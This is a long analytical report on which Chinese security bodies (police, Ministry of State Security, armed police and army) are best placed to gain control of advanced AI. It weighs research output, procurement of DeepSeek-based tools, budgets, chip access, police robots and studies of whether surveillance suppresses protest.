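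Minister Chen's most detailed statement on AI came in September, in a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration publishes. He described six risks. According to the Chinese summary of the article, he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as models that had brought hacking into a new stage, where AI fights AI. He complained that Chinese users were putting sensitive information into foreign AI products, and he worried about biased algorithms and the misuse of personal data. The article's opening, which David Cowhig translated into English, is much more enthusiastic about AI. In it, Chen repeats Xi Jinping's instructions to treat AI as a strategic industry and to make security the baseline.

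China Daily reports that Chen called for stronger security reviews, faster progress on laws covering AI research and use, and an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. The platform matters most for the question of control. It would give its operator little power if it only collected accident reports, but testing models before release would require access to the models themselves. Monitoring use would mean following an enormous flow of text, since Chen put China's daily consumption at more than 140 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In these accounts, Chen didn't say that the MSS should run the platform.

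Some signs suggest that the MSS is becoming a regulator. New rules on supply chain security put it in a joint mechanism with the ministries for industry, planning and commerce, according to Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*. In 2023 the leadership put Chen in charge of tougher scrutiny of foreign businesses. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the ministry's centralisation has left it freer to push other agencies to put security first.

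The MSS also has experience examining other people's technology. Thorne says the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which tests computer products, is almost certainly a public face of one of the ministry's former bureaus. Wu Shizhong, the BIETA researcher, directed it from 2005 to 2013. In 2003 Microsoft agreed to let the centre inspect the Windows source code. If a new AI law put the centre in charge of testing models, the ministry could gain access to the country's best systems through an ordinary review, without invoking its intelligence powers.

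For now, though, other agencies regulate AI companies. In September, the Cyberspace Administration reportedly acted on one of Chen's worries by investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude. The Ukrainian news site Internetua repeats this from an American report, so the details are second-hand. But the account fits the formal division of work, in which the MSS issues warnings and the Cyberspace Administration checks companies. The ministry seems to be lobbying for a regulatory role of its own. It would gain one if an AI law named it as a reviewer with the right to inspect model weights.

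### Whether the ministry could get custody first

The MSS could buy one model for all its bureaus without publishing a tender. It can also use its hackers' skills and the goodwill of companies it has helped to acquire chips. Those hackers might steal the weights of a foreign model, though that is speculation.

Whether this puts the MSS ahead depends on the model. With an ordinary open-weight system, the police may be as far along as the MSS or further. Shanghai's police have written a detailed plan to run a large model inside their own network, while no comparable MSS plan is public. The MSS has a better chance than the police of getting a leading model that a company hasn't released. It would need only one copy, for a fairly small number of analysts, and it can claim that secrecy is essential. City police bureaus would find such a request harder to justify, and no AI company would want its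 best weights in dozens of police server rooms.

The ministry's lead over the army is much less certain. Military intelligence has the same right to assistance under the National Intelligence Law, and a general can also claim secrecy. The legal argument therefore favors the ministry mainly over the police.

Even with a model and enough chips, the MSS would lack most of the records that matter for domestic control, because the police hold them. MSS officers can demand data for a case, but to look for protests across the country they would need a constant supply of data from city police bureaus. If custody is defined strictly, to include the data, the MSS could be the first to control advanced AI for hunting spies and still depend on the police to monitor the rest of the population.

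The MSS could also gain control of advanced AI without outsiders noticing. Police purchases of AI appear in tenders and newspaper articles, but the MSS kept BIETA out of public reporting for more than 30 years. The lack of any known MSS model is therefore only weak evidence that the ministry doesn't have one.

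## Models, chips, money and research: the police compared with the army

The army is ahead of the police in AI on most measures outsiders can count. It has published far more research, seems to have bought tools based on large language models sooner, and has a bigger budget. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because police records are scattered across thousands of local governments. And much of the army's AI is meant for fighting other armies, which does little to keep the party in power.

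### Ten years of research papers

Murdick and colleagues counted 49,105 Chinese-language AI papers from 2010 to 2019 whose authors gave a security body as their employer. PLA authors worked on 45,940 of them, MPS authors on 2,452 and PAP authors on 1,459, so the army produced about 19 papers for every one from the MPS. The counts overlap because some papers had authors from more than one body.

Size can't explain why the army published more AI papers than the police, since the police have more people. The PLA runs its own hospitals and research universities, such as the National University of Defense Technology. About 13 percent of its AI papers were medical, compared with 2 percent for the police, but even without medical papers, the army published about 17 for every one from the police.

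Most of the army's research had little to do with domestic control. The air force studied target recognition, the navy underwater detection, and the rocket force missile guidance. Army universities worked on robots for rough ground. The police studied how to recognise people by their faces, fingerprints and walk, how to detect forgeries, and how to follow a person through video. In 2017 an MPS research centre that sponsored some of the video papers unveiled a system for the airports in Nanjing and Chengdu. It was supposed to combine camera footage with passengers' social media profiles to pick out suspicious people and monitor crowds as they formed.

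The PAP had an unusual speciality, steganography, which the MSS-linked institute BIETA also studies. PAP authors wrote 22 papers in a group on hiding messages inside images and 27 in a group on detecting them. The PAP's engineering university also won five awards in 2020 for related projects. Murdick and colleagues suggest that the PAP may have done this research to monitor Chinese citizens. That's possible, but a force under military command also needs to protect its own messages. One or two enthusiastic laboratories could also have produced 49 papers over a decade.

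Language processing, the field that produced today's large language models, was a small part of this research. Only 383 of the 13,093 papers that Murdick and colleagues sorted by type were mainly about language. The army wrote 330 of them, seven times as many as the police, who wrote 47, and the PAP wrote six. The police share was 12 percent, more than double their share of AI papers overall, which fits a ministry that has many written reports to read.

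These figures are out of date because they stop before large language models became useful. They measure the amount of research each body published, not its quality, and they miss secret work and research by companies. A police bureau that buys its software from Huawei or iFlytek has no reason to write papers about it. The count is good evidence that the army had many more AI researchers than the police in 2019, and some of those people are probably running projects today, but it is weak evidence of which body has better tools now.

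### Who asked for DeepSeek

More recent evidence comes from procurement records. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, searched the army's procurement portal for tools based on DeepSeek, the Chinese models that spread through companies and government offices during 2025. They found that the army had explicitly requested such tools in dozens of documents over about six months.

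Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a firm in Shanxi province that builds its computers mainly around Huawei's processors and AI chips. Much of its revenue seems to come from selling AI hardware to the army and related bodies, in contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. A buyer that owns the hardware is much closer to having custody of an AI model than one that rents access by the month.

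Cheung and Lau found that the police were using DeepSeek "to a lesser extent". Some bureaus were trying it out to analyse video, combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the street. Most of these projects were still pilots, and police mainly used the model to draft documents and do other basic tasks.

This counts against the idea that the police would control advanced AI first. When a cheap, capable model arrived, the army included it in contracts while the police seem to have been experimenting. One would expect the police to adopt such a model faster than anyone, because they have the records and the daily need. The army's contracts also suggest that it can buy from private firms as easily as the police can, even though the police's years of work with private surveillance companies might have given them an advantage in buying commercial AI.

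However, Cheung and Lau rely on procurement documents for the army but mostly on journal articles for the police, and those articles often describe what a model could do. They cite a 2024 book for their statement that police mainly use DeepSeek for drafting. The model spread rapidly in 2025, so the book can't be good evidence of how police used it that year.

Counting police purchases would be much harder. The army's portal publishes about 25,000 notices a day, and a researcher can search them all in one place. City and county police advertise on many local sites, use different names for similar products, and may bury a language model inside a contract for a new command centre. If 400 bureaus each bought one DeepSeek tool, someone who checked a single city's site would probably find one purchase or none. (The army's portal is incomplete too, because it presumably leaves out the most secret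 purchases.)

Police tenders from 2026 suggest that at least one rich city, Shanghai, has moved well beyond drafting. Its Pudong, Minhang and Huangpu districts alone budgeted about 22 million yuan for AI and early-warning software. This makes the army's lead in 2025 look less secure, though it doesn't show that the police have caught up.

### What the army's researchers have designed

The army was adapting language models before DeepSeek became popular. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, examined army newspapers, research papers, patents and procurement records. In June 2024, researchers from the army's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described how they had adapted a model from the American company Meta to analyse public information for military intelligence. Army patents propose using language models to turn English-language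 websites into Chinese news briefs, or to process satellite pictures.

The most detailed design comes from a research institute of the state weapons maker Norinco, which applied to patent it in October 2024. The design starts with ChatGLM, a downloadable Chinese model. Engineers would collect five kinds of intelligence: public information, reports from human sources, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons. They would turn this material into nine datasets and use those to build two more. One would be kept up to date so the model can draw on the latest intelligence. The other would contain sample instructions that military specialists check and add to.

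The engineers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller amount of specialised material. Analysts query it using a template that sets out the model's role, the task, the background, the data and the kind of answer required. For example, an analyst might ask it to act as a specialist in public information and find everything about a particular person or place.

The same method would work for domestic control. One part of the design uses news reports and social media to link people, organisations, events and places, and another maps the contacts of spies and informants. With different data, the second part could map a labour organiser's contacts. The army would first need the police's records. The PAP might be able to get some of them, because the law already lets governments link their databases to it.

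A patent doesn't prove that anyone built the system. Haver has somewhat better evidence from a defence contractor that claims to have supplied the army with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public information. Haver concludes that parts of the army are probably taking first steps towards using such tools, but leaves open how far the army will use them and how well they will work. Contractors also have a reason to exaggerate.

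Some of the doubts come from the army itself. In February 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. Their colleagues wrote that June that language models invented too many facts for analysts to use them directly on public information. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an artillery academy who found DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles and preferred the "more compact" V3, although V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. (DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two have the same number of parameters, so this comparison is puzzling. Some army authors may not know the models very well.)

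Police researchers have also had political worries. In June 2024, a group at the People's Public Security University, which trains police, argued that careless use of ChatGPT could weaken the party's ideological leadership of intelligence work. Chinese models avoid some of that problem, but Haver points out that models designed to conform to party ideology could make military analysis less objective. The risk seems at least as serious for the police, because a model that has learned to avoid criticism of officials may be bad at understanding a caller who is angry with the mayor.

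### What a download leaves scarce

Any of the four bodies can download an open-weight model, so the difficulty is in running it well. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5 needs about 744 gigabytes of memory. Twelve AI chips with 64 gigabytes each can just about hold the model, but it also needs memory for the text it is working on, so a buyer would probably want two servers with eight chips each. The 100-billion-parameter model that Shanghai's police want needs only about 100 gigabytes and would fit comfortably on one server.

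A rich city can afford to host a good model itself, and a poor county might manage a small one. But a pair of servers, with sixteen chips in total, would be wasteful for most places because a small city doesn't get enough emergency calls to keep them busy. China has roughly 300 cities above the county level, and if each city's police bureau bought its own pair, they would need about 4,800 chips. A shared centre could do the same work with fewer, since it wouldn't need spare capacity for every city's busiest day at once.

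Engineers are harder to share. Norinco's design shows that after a model is downloaded, someone still has to collect and clean the data, write examples, have specialists check them, and test the result. A police bureau would have to do much the same with its emergency calls and case files, then repeat some of the work when a better model came out. The army can give this work to its own universities, while Shanghai's police plan to rely on their supplier's engineers.

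Open weights don't provide access to models that companies haven't released. The army projects in Haver's study used Chinese and foreign models that were already on the market. Some of the patents mention OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, which users normally reach through the developers' servers. An army institute that uses them that way has no custody of the models. The army's legal claim on a Chinese company's unreleased model is no stronger than the MSS's.

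### Guidelines that favour the province

The government doesn't want every county to run its own model. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the national planning agency issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). Under the guidelines, provinces may buy chips and models centrally and offer them to the governments below. Cities should follow their province's requirements, and counties should "in principle" use the models and computing power of the government above them and avoid building their own. The guidelines warn against "model silos", and officials have made much the same complaint about police databases for 20 years.

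The guidelines probably apply to the police, though they don't mention them by name. They address "government departments" in general, and a police bureau is a department of its local government. They also list "assisted law enforcement" as a suitable use, in which a model would record case data, look for clues, write reports and find similar cases. But much of the text concerns the government's ordinary office network, and a bureau could reasonably argue that different rules apply on the police's own internal networks.

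If police do follow the guidelines, custody of the models moves up from the county to the province, though not necessarily to the provincial police. The guidelines tell each province to set up one platform for all its government models, so a provincial data office could end up holding the model that police officers use. They also encourage arrangements in which companies build and run the systems and charge departments by usage. That would save money, but the police would not have custody of the models they use.

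National ministries have more freedom. Under the guidelines, they should consider training shared models for their own fields, which would give the MPS a reason to build one police model for the whole country. Departments with vertical leadership should also coordinate their models, chips and data from above. The MSS fits that description well, though the guidelines don't mention it either.

Secrecy rules could slow all of this down. Officials must not enter state secrets or sensitive information into unclassified models, and they must guard against leaks that occur when a model combines many harmless records. Police intelligence work combines records in almost exactly this way, so a ministry that wants to use its most valuable data needs a separate, classified system. The guidelines recommend steady progress on such systems under the national secrecy authority. This may be easier for the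 army and the MSS, which have long run classified networks.

The guidelines describe themselves as a "basic reference" and set no penalties. The Xinjiang contest showed that local police were still building their own models almost a year later, though some entries were probably small, single-task models that the guidelines don't cover.

### Chips after the November rule

A new American rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced chips outside China. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without having to import them.

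The rule probably has little direct effect on the police or the army. Neither would want to send its files to a data centre in another country, and both can run existing models on Chinese chips. The indirect effects could be larger. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access completely. The police and the army can download only what developers release, so their models would also improve more slowly.

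Companies that lose overseas chips will also want more of the chips inside China. A police bureau looking for sixteen chips would then compete with laboratories that want tens of thousands. If the shortage became severe enough, the leadership might have to decide who gets them, and a body with a recognised national priority would do better than a city government with spare money. The army would have a strong claim, and so would the MSS, which has reportedly been helping companies smuggle chips into the country and must know better than most where they end up.

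### Two budgets that are hard to compare

The army appears to have about seven times as much money as the police. The central government's 2026 budget gives 1.91 trillion yuan to defence, up 7 percent, and 258 billion to public security, up 5.9 percent, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown of Li Qiang's Work Report & 2026 Budgets Report*. The ratio was almost the same in 2025, when the central government spent 1.78 trillion yuan on defence and 244 billion on public security, according to the *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) by China's Ministry of Finance.

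Comparing central government spending on the police and the army is misleading, because local governments pay most of the cost of the police. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* explains that defence is an exception among the main budget categories because almost all official spending on it is central. CCTV+'s *China-Defense Spending Arrangement* (2026) puts the national defence budget for 2026 at 1.94 trillion yuan, only about 30 billion more than the central figure. There is no equivalent national figure for public security because the finance ministry doesn't publish national spending targets by category, according to MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances*.

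In 2022 China spent 1.44 trillion yuan on public security, and local governments paid 86 percent of it. If the central share was still 14 percent in 2025, the national total that year was about 1.74 trillion yuan, almost as much as the official defence figure.

But the "public security" budget also pays for courts, prosecutors, the justice ministry and the PAP. The police received about 833 billion yuan in 2022, or 58 percent of the total. At the same share, they would have received about 1 trillion yuan in 2025, though this is a rough estimate because the share may have changed.

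The PAP complicates the comparison because its money comes under public security even though the CMC commands it. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* puts the PAP's central budget for 2025 at 178.8 billion yuan, but notes that many people think this is far too low. Even so, that figure is nearly three-quarters of the central public security budget. With the PAP included, the forces under the CMC had about 1.96 trillion yuan in 2025, roughly twice the estimate for the police.

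The army probably spends more than the official figure. CSIS notes that official defence spending omits some military research and development, the spending most likely to include AI. In 2025 the US Defense Department estimated that China's real military spending might be 32 to 63 percent above the official budget. The public security total excludes the MSS, so outsiders can't tell how much it spends.

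These totals mostly pay for people, buildings, vehicles and weapons, and no published budget lists AI spending separately for either force. The army may have more money overall and still give its AI teams less than the police give theirs, although the research count makes that seem unlikely.

### What Beijing's police can buy

One city's budget gives a better idea of what police can afford. Beijing's municipal police bureau plans to spend 8.67 billion yuan in 2026, 2.3 percent more than it budgeted for 2025. About 74 percent is for staff and basic running costs, and the remaining 2.2 billion yuan is for projects. The bureau attributes the increase partly to promotions and higher social insurance payments, and partly to unspecified needs of police work.

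The bureau has set aside 1.44 billion yuan for procurement, including 922 million for services and 456 million for goods. The budget's description gives no figure for AI in either category, but it lists plans to buy 21 pieces of equipment worth more than 1 million yuan each, in addition to the 671 the bureau already has. A server with eight advanced AI chips would probably cost more than that, so the bureau will buy at most 21 large AI servers outright in 2026. Some of the 21 purchases will presumably be other things, such as laboratory instruments. The bureau could still rent computing power or pay a company to run a model, which would count as spending on services.

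Useful police software is cheap by this standard. Pudong's whole early-warning system has a budget of 16.5 million yuan, about 0.2 percent of what Beijing's police will spend this year. A bureau as rich as Beijing's could easily buy several such systems, but it would struggle to build a data centre to rival a national laboratory's.

Few other bureaus are as well off. China's Ministry of Finance admits that some local governments are in financial difficulty and that income from land sales is still falling. A city short of money may have to choose between buying a language model and paying its auxiliary officers. The army doesn't have this problem because its money comes from the central budget. Unpaid workers also seem most likely to protest in poor cities, so the police there may be unable to afford early-warning systems even though they need them most.

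Other bureaus publish even less. The Xinjiang Public Security Department reports a total income of 1.58 billion yuan in its 2025 accounts, *新疆维吾尔自治区公安厅2025年度部门决算公开说明*, but withholds its functions and structure. The figure seems to exclude the city and county bureaus below the department, so it can't show what the region spends on surveillance.

### The four measures side by side

The table lists the evidence for each body, with its date. The last column gives a judgement of how likely it is that the army is really ahead. This judgement is sometimes much less certain than the figures beside it.

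| Measure | Date of evidence | Police | MSS and PAP | Army | Confidence that the army leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI research | 2010–2019 | 2,452 papers | MSS not counted; PAP 1,459 | 45,940 papers | High for that period; low as a guide to today's tools |
| Buying language-model tools | 2025; Shanghai tenders 2026 | Mostly pilots in 2025; larger local plans in 2026 | Unknown | Dozens of notices for DeepSeek tools in six months | Medium for 2025; low for late 2026 |
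| Custody of models and chips | 2024–2026 | Shanghai plans to run a large model on its own network | Unknown | Adapted models, patents and purchases of AI hardware | Medium for ordinary models; low for unreleased ones |
| Money | 2025 | About 1 trillion yuan, estimated from 2022 shares | MSS secret; PAP at least 179 billion yuan | 1.78 trillion yuan officially, probably more | High for total spending; low for spending on AI |

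## From warning to force, and whether it stops protest

A warning about a protest achieves nothing until somebody acts on it, whichever agency has the better model. If software flags a building site where unpaid workers are planning to march on city hall, the city still has to visit the organisers, detain them or meet the crowd with force. An agency that owns the software but lacks the people to do this depends on agencies that have them, unless AI can do the work too.

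### From a visit to the army

The first person to visit a protest organiser may well be a neighbourhood worker rather than a police officer. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei explains that each neighbourhood grid of about 1,000 people has one paid attendant. At that ratio, a city of 10 million would have about 10,000 attendants. The crude warning system imagined earlier produced about 50,000 alerts in a city of that size, which would give each attendant about five visits on average. If a language model cut the list to 2,900, fewer than one attendant in three would have a visit to make.

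So in principle, a city can check even fairly unreliable alerts if it is willing to use neighbourhood attendants. Pei says, though, that officials find it hard to pay the attendants and to combine what they report, and police may not want to tell an attendant why someone is on a list. AI could replace some of the visits with phone calls. A phone robot like the one Shanghai's police want for parking complaints could also ring a worker who is owed wages and ask whether they have arrived. But a phone call frightens people less. Weber, who expects machines to take over much police work, agrees with Pei that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door.

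If a visit isn't enough, police can question the organisers. Questioning 20 people for three hours each, with two officers present, would take 120 officer hours, plus paperwork. AI could compile each person's records beforehand, suggest questions and type up the answers, but the officers would still spend most of those hours in the room.

Watching people takes far more labour. Around "sensitive dates", such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target, according to China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024). Pei estimates that two official blacklists contain 7.3 to 12.7 million people. If all of China's 2.6 million frontline police staff did nothing else, teams of five could watch 520,000 people, or 4 to 7 percent of those listed.

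Software saves the most work here. In 2015, police in Sichuan province were already using ticket alerts to stop blacklisted petitioners, a local official told Xu (*To Repress or to Co-opt?*, 2020). An alert saves five people from sitting outside a flat for a week, but officers still have to go to the station.

Software can sometimes also stop people from protesting. During the pandemic, a coloured code on people's phones determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, depositors in Henan province wanted to protest because they couldn't get their money out of rural banks, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) use the case in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* to show how easily officials could turn a health measure to political ends. The case also shows that a few officials with access to a database can keep many people at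 home, as long as someone checks phones at stations.

Detention still requires people to guard and transport prisoners, and cells to hold them. The Insider reports that Chinese prisons are testing AI cameras to monitor detainees' emotional state. If such cameras worked, fewer guards could watch more prisoners, but facial expressions are poor evidence of what a prisoner is about to do.

If several thousand workers reach city hall anyway and violence breaks out, the city may have to ask the military to send the People's Armed Police (PAP). Judging by the old rules, the force might number fewer than 100 people or perhaps 1,000. AI could estimate the size of the crowd from drone footage and suggest which streets to close, but it can't yet replace the police who line up across a street to block it. If the PAP isn't enough, the party could turn to the army, as it did in 1989, when it sent many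 thousands of soldiers against the Tiananmen protests.

Pei uses the term "preventive repression" for everything the state does before a crowd forms, and he thinks the party learned its value from 1989. Killing protesters ruins a government's reputation and exposes its weakness, and a ruler can't be certain that soldiers will obey the order. A visit from a neighbourhood worker carries none of those risks. The low-risk early steps belong mostly to the police and local party bodies, while the high-risk last ones belong to the military.

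### Pei's case for labour

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends more on labour and organisation than on technology. Part of the argument is that China has surprisingly few secret police. Pei told Kuo (2024), in *‘The Sentinel State’*, that the police ministry's political security bureau probably has about 100,000 officers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,000 full-time officers for a population many times smaller, and China would need 8.4 million to match that ratio.

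China manages with fewer because it spreads the work among universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees, which monitor people, often at their own expense. The party's political-legal commissions coordinate them. Pei says other communist states had no such bureaucracy.

Pei estimates from local government yearbooks that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people serve as general informants, mostly without pay, in addition to those the police recruit for themselves. Only about 3 percent of the general informants' reports concern known enemies of the party, such as dissidents or members of the banned Falun Gong movement. The other 97 percent cover what is going on in society and help officials learn where trouble may be developing.

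Even the cameras follow this pattern. The police ministry runs Skynet, an urban network that only police can use. The political-legal commissions are responsible for Sharp Eyes, which covers much of the countryside. Local governments, businesses and housing estates paid for many of its parts. Police have full access to Sharp Eyes but don't own it.

Pei also thinks people overrate the technology. A mask can defeat face recognition, and a phone can't track someone who leaves it at home. Cameras get dirty in a dusty country and need cleaning. He told Cheung that the system's biggest limitation is that it monitors known threats but can't foresee unknown ones.

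Pei's evidence on labour is much better than his evidence on technology. A county may boast in its yearbook about how many informants it has recruited, but the details of police software are secret, as Pei points out. Counting what appears in the yearbooks will therefore make the system look more dependent on people than it is. Even so, the informants clearly exist in huge numbers, and nobody would bother organising them if cameras were enough.

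Pei published the book in early 2024, before police had much use for language models. These models could replace some kinds of informants more easily than others. A model that reads every emergency call in Shanghai could replace much of the 97 percent, because people often complain openly about wages or landlords. It would be less help with an underground church whose members leave their phones at home. One police gazette from Shaanxi suggests how informants' work is divided. About 10 percent of police informants there infiltrated gangs, dissident groups and churches, which only a person can do. About 40 percent watched places such as railway stations and libraries, which cameras can also do. The rest passed on whatever they heard.

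Evidence suggests that AI was replacing some police labour even before language models arrived. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that local police hired fewer people in the year after they bought face-recognition AI, and that desk jobs made up a larger share of the new posts. This is consistent with police needing fewer people on patrol and more to look at screens. Nathan Attrill, who worked on the Australian study by Ryan and colleagues, says AI lets the party watch more people "with less effort" (quoted by ABC 17 News), though he doesn't say how much less.

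AI also creates work. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that if people have to check every alert, the alerts pile up and the speed that made AI attractive disappears. According to the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast, Chinese police reform still includes building up grassroots forces alongside the digital tools, which suggests the leadership doesn't expect software to replace them soon.

Pei is still right about the visits, the guarding and the arrests. He was probably right in 2024 that the system couldn't foresee unknown threats, but this is the claim that language models are most likely to overturn. He also warns that the system could become overwhelmed if an economic slump raised the share of people who need watching from 1 percent of the population to 2 percent. Language models would make part of that increase easier to handle, because they could read twice as many records with more chips. Doubling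 the number of five-person teams would be much harder, especially for local governments that are short of money.

### Robots, drones and driverless cars

Weber replies to Pei that the surveillance system has been able to watch and analyse but not to act physically, and that the party is now adding that ability. In March 2025, police in Hangzhou's Binjiang district introduced a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin. It belongs to a network of drones, driverless cars and two- and four-legged robots, which can recognise faces and make three-dimensional records of crime scenes. The aim is to have enough machines to patrol around the clock while some recharge.

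Police in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, use several kinds of robots, Ji Jing reports in Beijing Review. Traffic robots at junctions tell people off for riding without a helmet or carrying too many passengers. The head of the police bureau's big-data division says it has developed more than 20 specialised robot dogs for jobs ranging from bomb disposal to guiding crowds. An unmanned vehicle carries the dogs to where they are needed.

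The police plan to have the machines patrol housing estates by themselves along set routes. If a robot notices an incident, it will report to the command centre, and officers wearing augmented-reality glasses will look through its cameras and direct what happens next. One officer could presumably cover several estates this way. The officer would still have to send someone if the incident turned out to be a fight. (This is state media describing a police force that is proud of its robots, so the plan may be running ahead of the machines.)

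A researcher from the Ministry of Public Security told the police conference Wang attended that robots could reduce the need for officers on street patrol. That seems plausible, since most of a patrol is walking around and looking, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to stopping someone.

| Machine | Where | Watching | Warning | Using force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robots | A railway heritage park in Beijing, June 2026 (Mei) | All-round cameras and AI | Not described | None described |
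| Traffic robots | Wuxi, 2026 (Ji) | Cameras at junctions | Speak to riders | None described |
| Robot dogs | Wuxi, 2026 (Ji) | First look at dangerous scenes | Guide crowds | None described |
| Humanoid robot, drones and driverless cars | Hangzhou, since 2025 (Weber) | Face recognition | Not described | No power of arrest |
| Robot dog with a net | A police expo, September 2026 | Looks for raised knives | Not described | Fires a net, according to its makers |

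The Beijing entry comes from a photograph Mei published with the RAND study, so it shows that the robots are there but not how well they work.

No public source documents a Chinese police or PAP system in service that uses physical force without a human decision. Weber wrote in October 2025 that robots could identify suspicious behaviour but couldn't arrest anyone, and quoted the police maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Police could drop that maxim more easily than a law, and Weber expects robots to start arresting dissidents. One can be less confident that the PAP has no such system, because much less is public about its machines than about those of city police, who like to show theirs off.

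The robot dog with the net comes closest to an exception, since its makers say it can respond to many situations by itself. If firing the net is one of those responses, the machine decides whom to catch. But this was a demonstration at an expo, and nobody has reported a police force using the dog this way.

The health codes are a more serious case, even though no robot was involved. A person's code could turn red because of a cutoff in the software, and the person might then have to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. The people enforcing the restrictions went by the colour on the phone. A police force could give software similar power by telling officers to detain anyone above a certain score, which would leave very little room for human judgement even though officers carried out the detentions.

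### Whether face recognition reduced unrest

Cities with many protests tend to buy more surveillance, so someone comparing cities might wrongly conclude that surveillance AI causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem.

One study used 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that software compiles from news reports. Only about one in four were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as a threat to boycott something. The study matched the incidents to 28,023 contracts between public security bodies and face-recognition companies by prefecture, an area that usually contains a city and its surrounding counties. When unrest rose in a prefecture, its police bought more face-recognition AI in the following quarter.

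To find out whether the purchases worked, the researchers needed something that makes unrest more likely but that police don't control. They used local weather, which helps predict whether unrest will break out in a particular place when there is already unrest elsewhere in China. Thunder was one of the best predictors. They could then test whether weather that favors protest had less effect where the police already owned more AI.

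When the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger (a measure of how much the stock typically varies), the weather's effect on protest was about a quarter smaller. A spell of protest-prone weather that would otherwise add 20 incidents would add about 15. With a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together, the effect fell by about half, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

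Although the weather is close to random, purchases of police AI are not. Prefectures that buy it might also have better governments, which could calm people down for other reasons. But AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, showed no such effect, and accounting for police hiring made little difference. These checks can't rule out the possibility that a police chief bought face recognition and recruited more informants in the same year.

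There are two reasons to treat these results with some caution. First, in the simplest version of the test, the main finding falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it meets the threshold once the researchers account for population. Second, in quarters with average weather, prefectures with more AI and cameras had more unrest. That may only be because places with more unrest buy more equipment, but it makes the figure of one half harder to interpret. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

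*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer paper for an August 2026 conference, supports the same conclusion with far more data. It links 136,330 protests to cities' purchases of face recognition and to cameras that software found in 8.2 million street photographs. Cities with face recognition had fewer protests, especially where they also had many cameras. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 metres and may have pushed some protests a block or two away. This suggests that the police gain more from knowing who the organisers are than from making everyone feel watched. But the city-level result is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence about the direction of causation than the weather study.

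### Whether surveillance led to more arrests

Xu asked instead whether local governments repress more people once they have better surveillance. Xu compared how counties changed after they got a new system with how other counties changed over the same years. If both groups had been changing in the same way beforehand, a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to the system.

Xu first applied this to the Golden Shield project, which connected police databases. About 40 prefectures had completed its first phase by 2005. Counties in those prefectures then spent 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than spending in other counties would predict. A second method, which allows for high-spending counties being more likely to get the system, puts the difference at 3.6 percent. The true figure probably lies between the two. Welfare spending grew more slowly in the same places, so the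 unpaid workers might get less help as well as face more police.

The second test used street cameras, which the ministry and provincial governments piloted in 660 counties and urban districts, in three waves that finished in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu combined data on these pilots with a list of political prisoners kept by a commission of the US Congress, which gave 4,531 usable detentions between 2006 and 2017. Counties averaged 0.13 such detentions a year, and the cameras added about 0.1, so 100 counties would have about 23 detentions a year instead of 13.

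The comparison looks fairly sound. In the last and largest wave, arrests in the two groups followed almost identical trends before the cameras arrived. The pilots were demonstration projects spread across all the provinces, and past arrests didn't predict which counties took part. The result also holds without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests are most common. However, the list only includes prisoners whom outsiders heard about.

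By 2017 the gap between the two groups had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have locked up most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. It's also possible that the other counties had installed cameras of their own, since the pilots were meant to show them how.

Xu concludes that better surveillance probably makes dictators less reliant on the military and paramilitary forces, because the police can stop opponents before a crowd forms. This is the article's most important claim for the question of whether police or soldiers control AI, but the data don't test it because the spending figures leave out both the PAP and the army. Testing it would require records of how often cities asked for armed police before and after they got the cameras, and those records are secret.

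### From faces to language

Both studies are about older technology. Police use face recognition to identify people, but they might use a language model to work out what someone is planning. That could make language models better at prevention, because they might help police find an organiser whom nobody had put on a list. Anastasopoulos and Lian are doubtful, because they think AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect and far less reliable at picking risky people out of millions.

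The effect could also be smaller because most big cities already have face recognition. A city's first face recognition system lets police do something they couldn't do before. Police who buy a language model in 2026 are adding it to cameras, phone tracking and ticket alerts that already catch many of the same people.

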